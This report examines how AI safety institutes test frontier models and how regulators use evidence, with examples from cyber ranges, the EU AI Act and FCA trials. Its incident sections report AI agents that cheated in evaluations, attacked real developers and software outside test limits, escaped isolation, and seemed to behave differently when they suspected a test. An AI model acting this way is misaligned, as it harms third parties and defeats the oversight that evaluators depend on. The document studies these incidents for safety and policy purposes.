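The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its research would inform policy in the UK and abroad and provide technical tools for regulation. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems, looking at capabilities such as hacking and knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology.

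The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It took its present name in June 2025, when the department told it to agree on voluntary tests with companies and develop voluntary standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the UK, US and Japanese institutes of the time as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers.

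The EU AI Office both tests models and enforces the law. The AI Act gives the Commission, of which the office is part, a series of powers over providers of general-purpose models:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
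3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert. Since 2 August 2026, a provider that refuses access or ignores a required measure has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

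| Body | Can it compel access to a model? | Can it enforce rules? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No, it relies on voluntary agreements | No |
| US CAISI | Set up to rely on voluntary agreements | Set up without enforcement powers |
| EU AI Office | Yes, through the Commission | Yes, through the Commission |

### How a test runs

A test of a company's unreleased model starts with an access agreement. The institute and the company have to settle which version of the model the institute will see, for how long, and whether the company will switch off its filters. AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It extended its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

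Institutes can test open-weight models without such an agreement, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Institutes still need permission to test the unreleased models that matter most to rule-makers.

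The institute then designs tasks. To test hacking ability, AISI often uses a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent has to break into. The designers must also decide how much computing power the agent may use. AISI found that raising the limit changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be improving. A tight limit can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

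In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating may make a model look more capable than it is, so staff have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

Testers can run a model with its safeguards off to measure what it could do if someone bypassed them or stole the model. They can also run the same model with its safeguards on to measure how well the safeguards work. A regulator deciding whether a product is fit for sale would want both results.

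After testing, the institute tells the developer what it found. The government says in the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI is already helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. The institute publishes its findings later, if at all, and has to keep some details private because they would help attackers. Fixing a problem privately protects users sooner than a public report would, but other regulators do not learn that the problem existed.

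### The hardest simulated network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design.

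Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers planted for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentional route in. Success there is much more informative, because a model has to find a weakness the designers did not plant.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

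| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

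Twelve successes out of 12 do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 90% would get a perfect score more than a quarter of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and that difference is far too large to be luck.

The test conditions make it harder to say what would happen to a real company. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, whereas a real company's security staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect public versions, which have their safeguards on. The test is therefore strong evidence about the models' hacking ability but weak evidence about the danger from ordinary users.

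### A company's own threshold

A test result can take effect fastest through a threshold that the developer has set for itself. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, ranks models by what they could do, and "Critical" is the highest level. The 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level for hacking. This is a documented link between a state test and a company's threshold, but it is unclear whether the test led to the rating. AISI tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model with the Critical rating in mid-November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI could have known AISI's results when it settled on the rating, or it could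 have reached the same conclusion from its own tests.

The rating matters because of the protections that come with it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for the improvement, and it also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. About one attempt in 12 still got through. An attacker who could try eight different tricks, each with that chance of working, would succeed at least once about half the time, unless OpenAI blocked the account first.

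AISI tested the model's ability to carry out attacks, but OpenAI itself measured the model's refusals. A regulator would want an outsider to check the refusal figure too, since the public relies on it. AISI also tests safeguards, and in February 2026 it published an automated method for breaking the strongest defences then available.

A company threshold is weaker than a rule because the company writes it, decides when a model has crossed it, and can change it. AISI's agreement makes OpenAI's rating more credible. If AISI had disagreed, it could have published its objection but could not have changed the rating.

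### Standards and codes of practice

Institutes can also influence how others test AI. In a joint exercise on AI agents, published in July 2025, Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led work on hacking. The Singapore-led part used two models and nine languages. The participants focused more on finding out which test methods worked than on how the models scored. The international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue agreeing on good practice.

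AISI went further in October 2026, when it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier companies most urgently need and said it would develop them with industry and others. These practices could eventually become a standard, but they are still the institute's view and are not binding.

The EU has a more direct route. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can follow the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the most capable models, but it does not settle details such as how many days they should get or whether they should see a version without filters. The institutes could use their experience to help settle these details, because they know which conditions changed their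 results.

A standard that fixes a capability level would go out of date quickly. AISI measures the longest hacking task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need, and tracks how fast that length grows. In November 2025 it estimated that the length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the older estimate implies almost a threefold increase and the newer one nearly a sixfold increase. Newer models then exceeded even the revised trend. A committee that had set a limit based on the November figure might have found it out of date almost immediately, so standards on how to test are likely to last longer than standards on what score is acceptable.

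### Ministers, agencies and legislatures

The Zero Energy result led to official advice within hours. On 1 December, the day AISI published, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changed the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

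The advice responds directly to the test, so the cause is unusually clear here. It also came quickly because the NCSC had already reviewed the design of the range. But the NCSC advises organisations on how to protect themselves and does not regulate AI companies, so its advice places no duty on the company whose model broke into the network.

A minister could go further, and AISI is well placed to inform ministers because it is part of a minister's department. That closeness also makes AISI's influence hard to trace, because a minister can hear about a result in a private briefing and then announce a decision that cites several reasons.

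The US government has made the connection even harder to follow. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but did not release it. There may be good security reasons to keep some tests secret, but without the framework, outsiders cannot check whether a given result should have led to a particular decision or whether officials treated two companies alike.

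Legislators can use test results as a reason to pass a law, or they can write testing into the law itself, as the AI Act does. A general-purpose model faces stricter duties if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission can judge using technical tools and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, so a test result can change which rules apply to a company without an amendment to the Act.

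California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they can comply by reporting that none did.

### Testing by permission

Voluntary access has worked better than its critics might expect. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off before release, and AISI then published a result that would worry many of OpenAI's customers. A company might give a body that could fine it only what the law required. Araujo and colleagues called the institutes' relationship with industry productively close.

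Outside tests can also reveal exceptions to a company's account of its own model. OpenAI's safety overview described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within what users had authorised. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software that others rely on, without authorisation, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true, since OpenAI measured behaviour across many situations and AISI examined one dangerous kind of behaviour. A regulator that had read only OpenAI's overview would not have learned about these attacks.

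The first argument against voluntary access is that the company controls what the institute sees. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer version. AISI reported that the newer version scored higher and was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Anyone relying on the pre-release test would have underestimated the newer version's abilities. Models often improve between versions, so this does not suggest that Anthropic held anything back, but it shows why evaluators also need access after launch.

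Voluntary access also makes the evidence uneven across companies. When AISI published its results, it had run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, though it expected to test other companies' models later. Until then, it will be unclear whether the result is specific to OpenAI's models or common across the industry. If a company declines a test, there may be no public record of the refusal.

Evaluators given too little time with a model may miss a dangerous ability, and those given too little information about it may exaggerate one. But deeper access makes an unreleased model easier to steal, because more people and computers can reach it.

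Araujo and colleagues also reported a concern that closeness to companies might affect the institutes' impartiality, a form of regulatory capture. Compulsory access would not by itself remove this risk, since the EU AI Office also has to work with the companies it evaluates.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that testing before release leaves a gap, because AI systems behave differently once they are used in real organisations with old software and busy staff. To rely less on AI companies, they propose an international monitoring body, independent of developers, that would look for signs of trouble in public sources such as conversations that users have shared. Safety institutes would help the body get data that companies keep private.

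The proposal is based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and the researchers say that their methods have not been validated on confirmed cases of AI escaping human control. They also accept that public sources alone are not enough to detect such a case in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most useful records belong to companies. The proposal would therefore reduce but not end regulators' dependence on voluntary access. The researchers consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable step.

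### When the test itself does harm

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause the problem they are meant to prevent. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no resulting harm in the outside world.

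AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs on two ranges. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures should not be read as the models' general rates of misbehaviour, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, since later agents picked up some of its work.

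AISI partly blamed its own choices. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters, as evaluators commonly did, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the intended limits, though agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran.

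The institute then changed how it tests:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges.
- It is adding live monitoring that can flag or block an action outside the test's limits.
- It designs evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

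AISI also began to look for similar behaviour it might have missed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned around 40,000 past records of agents' activity, containing close to four million messages. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

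Later research made the incident look less like a simple misunderstanding. In October AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore come from models behaving differently in apparent tests, which would make the results a poorer guide to normal use.

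The French and Dutch data protection authorities face nothing like this danger when they query a model or chat with an app, because those systems can only answer. An institute that gives an agent tools and a hard goal needs security staff, live monitoring and isolated networks, which a small regulator would struggle to afford. Tighter controls also make tests less realistic, since a real attacker would have access to the whole internet. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic enough, but sensible restrictions on a model might cause a future test to understate its ability.

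Companies have the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal hacking evaluation when they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. According to Hiscott and colleagues, members of Congress demanded urgent action to investigate and prevent a repeat. The incidents strengthen the case for rules on how anyone, including a state body, conducts such tests.

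### Who would test in the United States, and who could block?

OpenAI published the policy proposals in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* partly in response to its own incident. It wants a harmonised framework for transparency and accountability at frontier companies, and stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. It also wants governments to require developers, the services that run AI models, and the organisations that use them to secure the systems they control.

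The proposal would give bodies such as CAISI a larger role in testing. It would also help OpenAI, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than different rules in each state, and a government test could reassure customers. A public tester with more staff and more reliable access would still address the weaknesses of voluntary testing, whoever suggested it.

The document is much less definite about stopping a model. It favours slowing development through joint action by companies and government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier, but it leaves the concrete proposals to a later document. It does not settle who would act if a public body found a dangerous ability and the company still wanted to release the model.

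In the EU, the Commission can both test a model and restrict it. An American agency with both powers could act on its own findings, but companies might share less with it than they now share with AISI. Congress could instead let one body test and another decide, which would protect the tester's working relationship with companies. The deciding body would then need its own technical staff, because a company facing a block would almost certainly dispute the test.

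## Does a regulator's own evidence make its rules better?

A regulator that runs its own studies chooses what to test and sees every result, while one that relies on companies sees mostly what they decide to submit. This difference matters even if the companies' studies are as good as the regulator's.

### One favourable study out of five

Suppose a regulator has to decide on 100 AI products, half of them harmful. A study finds a harmful product safe 20% of the time and a safe product safe 80% of the time.

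If the regulator runs one study of each product, 10 of the 50 harmful products and 40 of the 50 safe ones will pass. So 10 of the 50 products that pass, or 20%, are harmful.

Now suppose each firm runs five studies of its own product and submits one favourable result if it gets any. A harmful product fails all five studies only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so about 34 of the 50 harmful products get a favourable result, as do nearly all the safe ones. About 84 products pass, and 34 of them, or 40%, are harmful. No firm has faked anything, and each submitted study looks as sound as the regulator's would have.

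The 40% figure assumes that the five studies make their mistakes independently, that every firm submits a favourable result if it has one, and that the regulator never sees the others. If all five studies share a flaw, such as the same unrealistic test questions, extra attempts help a harmful product less and the figure falls towards 20%. With many more independent attempts, it rises towards 50%, and the regulator then learns nothing from the submission, because half the products were harmful to begin with. If only one product in ten were harmful to begin with, the chance of harm would be about 3% with the regulator's study and 7% with the firm's selected one.

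The regulator could also solve this problem without a laboratory, because the advantage comes from seeing all the results, whoever produced them. If firms had to hand over all five results and the regulator followed the majority, a "safe" verdict would leave only about a 6% chance of harm, much lower than after the regulator's single study. The regulator would need to know that firms had run only five studies, perhaps by making them register each one before starting it.

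Regulators can also be selective with evidence, as when an agency that has already announced a policy runs several analyses and publishes only the one that supports it. Greenstone (2009), in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation*, argues that officials find it hard to conclude that their own policies have failed, and that people closely involved in a rule see its benefits more clearly than its costs. He therefore wants independent researchers to evaluate rules, and wants governments to release the data so that others can catch mistakes.

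### What a clean trial cannot rule out

Regulators' trials of AI are often small, and people can easily read too much into a small trial with no failures. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or about 3/*n* for larger trials.

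| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | A trial of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | Firms in the FCA's second live-testing cohort |
| 100 | 3% | Patients in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot |
| 500 | 0.6% | Patients in the pilot's next stage |

The upper limit is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result, and the true rate may be far lower. But a regulator that approves a product has to consider the worse possibilities. At a failure rate of 0.6%, a system that handled a million prescriptions would get 6,000 wrong. A trial would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

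The limit also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half, the true limit for 500 clean cases doubles to about 1.2%.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the space shuttle Challenger as an example of a misleading record. It flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth in 1986. Nine flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, but the run of successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings about the danger. A regulator should therefore give weight to a plausible account of how a system could fail, even if no trial has yet produced the failure.

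### Volunteers, observers and new versions

A bigger trial does not help if the firms that take part are unrepresentative of the market. It only makes the regulator more confident in the wrong figure. Suppose AI systems fail 1% of the time at the careful half of firms and 5% of the time at the other half. The market average is 3%, but if careful firms are four times as likely to volunteer, the average among volunteers is 1.8%.

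A US Medicare trial offers an unusually clear test of the effects of voluntary participation. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, tried paying a single fixed amount for a hip or knee replacement and the care that follows, instead of paying for each service separately. According to *Voluntary Regulation*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the experiment covered 171 metropolitan areas. Hospitals assigned to the new payments had to take part. The trial was due to last five years, but after two years the government let half of those hospitals choose whether to participate.

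Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary Regulation*, compared the hospitals that stayed with those that left. Hospitals were more likely to stay if they could earn more under the new payments without changing anything, or if they had changed their behaviour a lot while the scheme was compulsory. The researchers estimated that the voluntary version wasted money on payments to hospitals and left society worse off than under the status quo. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives*, a study of another voluntary Medicare scheme, also found that hospitals were more likely to join if the payment formula predicted a larger gain for them.

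A regulator that had studied only the volunteers would have misjudged how the typical hospital responded. AI sandboxes and live tests have the same weakness, though the bias can go either way. Careful firms may be more likely to volunteer, which would make AI look safer than it is. But the FCA's original sandbox favoured products that did not fit the rules, which could make AI look more troublesome than it is. Ahern traces the idea of the sandbox to Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who took drug trials as the model. But drug trials usually assign patients at random, and sandboxes do not assign firms that way. Ahern also reports little research on whether sandboxes work, and disagreement among policymakers about whether they increase competition.

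Supervision can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago, found that workers' output rose briefly after almost any change in the lighting, perhaps because they knew they were being watched. This became known as the Hawthorne effect, though whether the experiment caused the improvement is still disputed. Similarly, in a live test of an AI complaints tool, a bank's staff may check the output more carefully than they would a year later.

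A firm might also behave well in a trial to influence the rule that follows. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, think this is less of a worry when many businesses take part, because each has little effect on the result. One firm in a cohort of eight can affect the result a great deal.

AI products also change faster than regulators can test them. Suppose a service handles 100 cases a month and its developer replaces the underlying model every three months. Each version will handle at most 300 cases, so even a perfect record could not show that its failure rate is below about 1%. A regulator can combine results from different versions only if it has reason to think they fail in similar ways. Findings about people are likely to stay accurate longer, because customers' ability to understand a loan will probably change less in a year than a language model does.

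### How to measure whether a rule is good

Greenstone's main complaint is that governments judge a rule before it takes effect, when they know least about it, and rarely evaluate it afterward. The example is the catalytic converter, which US pollution standards effectively required in new cars in the 1970s. Opponents commonly claimed that it would add up to $300 to the cost of a car, but it added about $165. Carmakers warned that fuel economy could fall by 20%, but the first model fitted with a converter had 13.5% better fuel economy than its predecessor. Critics also expected the converters to need replacing every 25,000 miles, but they still worked reasonably well after 50,000.

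Such comparisons between forecast and result are one way to measure rule quality. The table suggests measures for each part of the definition.

| Part of rule quality | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Fits the facts | The gap between the effects the regulator forecast and those that followed |
| Reaches its aim at reasonable cost | Benefits compared with costs, including costs to customers |
| Firms can follow it | How often firms that try to comply get it wrong, and how often they read it differently |
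| Can be corrected | The time between the first good evidence of a fault and the amendment |

The cost per life saved can differ enormously between rules. Greenstone cites a study that collected US agencies' own estimates of this cost for their regulations. The estimate was about $100,000 for childproof lighters and $100 billion for a rule on waste disposal sites. Greenstone distrusts the exact figures because the agencies produced them before the rules took effect.

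All these measures require an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. If scams involving AI fall after a new rule, the cause could be the rule, better spam filters or a police operation. Random assignment is the best way to separate these causes, but sometimes a cut-off set by officials can be used instead. In the 1980s, for instance, American environmental officials scored hazardous waste sites from 0 to 100 and made those above 28.5 eligible for a federal clean-up. Greenstone and a co-author could compare house prices near sites just above and just below the cut-off, since those sites were similar in most other ways.

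The EU AI Act also has a cut-off, at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations used in training. But a developer can choose to stay just below it, and very few models are near it, so a comparison would be much less informative.

### A rule the FCA tested, made and then checked

Nobody has compared a large sample of rules that regulators based on their own research with similar rules made without it. The available evidence is mostly individual cases. The Policymaker's *Driving regulatory reform* describes how the environment regulator in New South Wales, Australia, worked with 16 councils to test four ways of reducing litter from smokers. All four reduced litter, and the most effective gave smokers a sense of ownership over a clean area. The result informed the state's guidelines. The same article recommends research teams inside regulators, such as the one at Ofgem, the UK's energy regulator. The NSW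 Productivity and Equality Commission's *Smarter regulation through experiments* (2025) sets out how the state should test its regulations more generally.

The FCA went further in its work on insurance renewals by running an experiment, making a rule and later measuring the rule's effects. This work did not involve AI, but it shows what a good trial can miss.

Most home and motor insurance policies in Britain renew automatically, and some insurers raised the price each year. At three home insurers, customers who had stayed for five years paid on average 70% more than new ones. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials with one home insurer, two motor insurers and more than 300,000 customers. The trials tested four changes to renewal notices: showing last year's premium next to the new one, adding a leaflet, using simpler language,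 and sending a reminder.

Showing last year's premium raised the share of home insurance customers who switched or negotiated by 3.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 11% to 18%. Among customers with the steepest price increases, the share rose by 4.7 points. Showing the premium had no statistically significant effect at the two motor insurers, where prices showed little sign of rising at renewal. The leaflets, simpler wording and reminders had little or no effect.

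The FCA then required insurers to show last year's premium on renewal notices from April 2017. It credits the trials only "in part", and insurers' representatives and Which? had already called for the change. The trials may have helped most clearly by keeping the FCA from requiring reminders, which sounded sensible but would have cost money. The rule still included short messages encouraging customers to shop around, although the leaflets with similar advice had not worked.

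The FCA later analysed 22 million transactions to find out what the rule had done.

| Market | Effect on switching and negotiating in the trials | Effect after the rule | Renewal prices compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Rose | Fell | Lower |
| Motor | No significant change | Rose | Lower |
| Pet | Not tested | Rose | Higher |

The trials got the direction of the change in home insurance switching wrong and missed the increase in motor insurance switching. (An FCA article on the results is inconsistent about home insurance. It states in one place that switching rose less than predicted and in another that it fell.) The FCA suggests that insurers reacted to the rule, and that home and motor insurers may have raised prices by less because they expected customers to notice increases. The average rise in home insurance was then £16, less than the £29 saving that customers had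 told researchers would make switching worthwhile. In motor insurance the average rise was £60, more than the £32 saving needed. A trial that temporarily changes some customers' letters gives a company little reason to change its prices, so it cannot reveal this kind of reaction.

Even so, the FCA estimated that the rule saved customers between £39 million and £330 million a year and cost about £4 million a year, so even the lowest estimate of the benefit was nearly ten times the cost. The FCA had correctly concluded from its trials that the change would be useful, but it misjudged how the change would work.

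It was also a limited success. In 2021 the FCA completed a much stronger rule, which stopped home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. The FCA forecast that this would save £4.2 billion over ten years (FCA). The trials could not have led to this rule, because they only tested which notice worked best. Research on AI explanations has the same limitation. An experiment can find the best way to explain a lending algorithm's decision, but requiring lenders to fix the algorithm might help customers more. The FCA's own experiment on credit decisions also showed that which explanation works best can depend on the choice of test cases.

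### Assigning the rule itself at random

Abramowicz and colleagues, three US law professors, want governments to test laws the way researchers test drugs, by applying a rule to randomly chosen firms or places and not to others. Participation would be mandatory, so the results wouldn't be skewed by who volunteers. A 1991 US law, for instance, let the Department of Labor require randomly chosen benefit claimants to take part in a job-search programme.

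Their main example from regulation is an experiment by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets. The SEC restricted short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. Opponents thought the restrictions made markets less efficient, and supporters thought they prevented manipulation. Officials sorted the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of 3,000 US companies, by stock exchange and trading volume, and exempted every third one from the restrictions. This was close enough to random that the exempt and restricted companies should have been alike.

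From May 2005 the SEC compared stocks with and without restrictions on short selling. Short selling was about 8% lower where the restrictions applied, and the gap between buying and selling prices was no different. The SEC's economists concluded that lifting the restrictions had done no overall harm to the market. The SEC abolished them in 2007, a decision that closely matched the evidence.

However, the experiment took place in fairly calm markets, so, as Abramowicz and colleagues point out, it could not easily test whether the restrictions would steady prices in a crash. In 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC introduced a narrower version of the restrictions that applies only when a share has fallen sharply in one day. A randomised trial of a rule gives good evidence about the conditions in which it ran, but regulators often care most about rare conditions.

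Such experiments are harder with AI. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, which is too few to divide into groups. Groups can also affect each other. If only some chatbots had to carry warnings, users might move to the others, and the comparison would mix the effect of the warning with the effect of the move. Abramowicz and colleagues advise randomising at a level where such spillovers are small, for example by giving different speed limits to different areas instead of to different drivers on the same road. This approach would suit rules that affect many separate customers or firms, such as rules on how a bank must tell people that an AI system rejected them.

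They also suggest that US agencies publish a "randomization impact statement" with each new rule. It would describe the experiment behind the rule and its results, or explain why the agency ran none. Acceptable reasons would include urgency and overwhelming existing evidence. Courts could examine these reasons, as they already examine an agency's answers to comments.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that politics keeps policy trials from settling the questions they test. Once a trial begins, groups that gain from it organise to keep it. Calling it an experiment protects their access but also gives critics a standing reason to demand changes, so each side keeps producing evidence for its own position. The institute's example is a US scheme for sharing radio frequencies.

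Greenstone would require an independent board to review each rule by a deadline, and any rule it had not reviewed would lapse. This would stop failed rules from staying in force just because nobody reviewed them. But opponents of a good rule would benefit from delaying its review, and an underfunded board could let useful protections lapse. An expiry date is safer for a waiver, since the old protection returns when the waiver lapses.

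### Should rules wait for evidence?

Good trials take years, and people in AI policy disagree sharply about what to do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. Early rules may be useless or harmful, while delay may leave people exposed to those risks.

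Some argue for a high standard of proof. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood marginal risk, the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The insurance case gives this position some support, since even regulators with excellent data misjudged how a market would react. A strict rule based on a wrong guess can also be hard to remove once companies have built their businesses around it.

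Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence.

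Their case depends on the claim that waiting does not by itself bring better evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, because the records might be used in court. Some harms are also harder to measure. Testers can easily count a chatbot's openly offensive statements about a group, but not the subtler associations it makes. In effect, the whole industry resembles the example of the five studies, where the public record contains the favourable result and waiting longer does not reveal the others.

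Casper and colleagues also point to earlier industries that called for more proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". People can abuse calls for more proof, but that does not mean everyone who makes them is insincere or wrong.

They propose 15 measures, including:

- registering advanced models with the government;
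- risk assessments by the developer and by independent outsiders;
- reports on how people use a model after its release;
- prompt reporting of serious incidents;
- protection for whistleblowers.

In February 2025, by their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The UK had adopted one, by setting up its AI institute.

Casper and colleagues reply to the objection that these measures would burden companies by saying that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That argument works for the large firms the measures mainly target, but it is less convincing for small companies, or if officials have no time to read the reports. They consider the cost of registering a few extra companies by mistake practically negligible, but they don't measure it.

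Another objection is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen because lawmakers found the information persuasive, and evidence is meant to persuade. A sceptic could answer that most of the 15 measures collect evidence of risk and few collect evidence of benefit, so lawmakers would get a one-sided view. Asking for both in the reports on how people use a model would easily fix this.

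People who stress evidence can arrive at a similar policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats evidence as the foundation for AI policy and, because current evidence is limited, recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy". Because the science of testing AI is immature, it accepts systematic analysis as evidence and does not insist on randomised trials. SB 53, which California adopted later that year, includes disclosure duties of this kind. The two positions largely agree on process rules, but they differ on how much proof a government should need before it restricts a model, and on who should bear the loss if that proof never arrives.

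A stricter view would put the burden of proof on developers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI policy in US states, found that policy reports barely considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. It raises the precautionary principle as an alternative, which would require those who promote a technology to show benefits that justify its spread. Drug approval already works roughly this way. Greenstone uses the same comparison to argue that governments should test their rules before applying them widely.

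The comparison with drugs is weaker for general-purpose AI. A drug company tests a treatment for a particular illness, but a chatbot has thousands of uses, and nobody could run a trial of each before release. Requiring proof for everything would also deny people the benefits of safe products while they waited. It makes more sense to put the burden of proof on developers for specific claims or dangerous uses. UK data protection law already requires developers to justify training models on scraped personal data.

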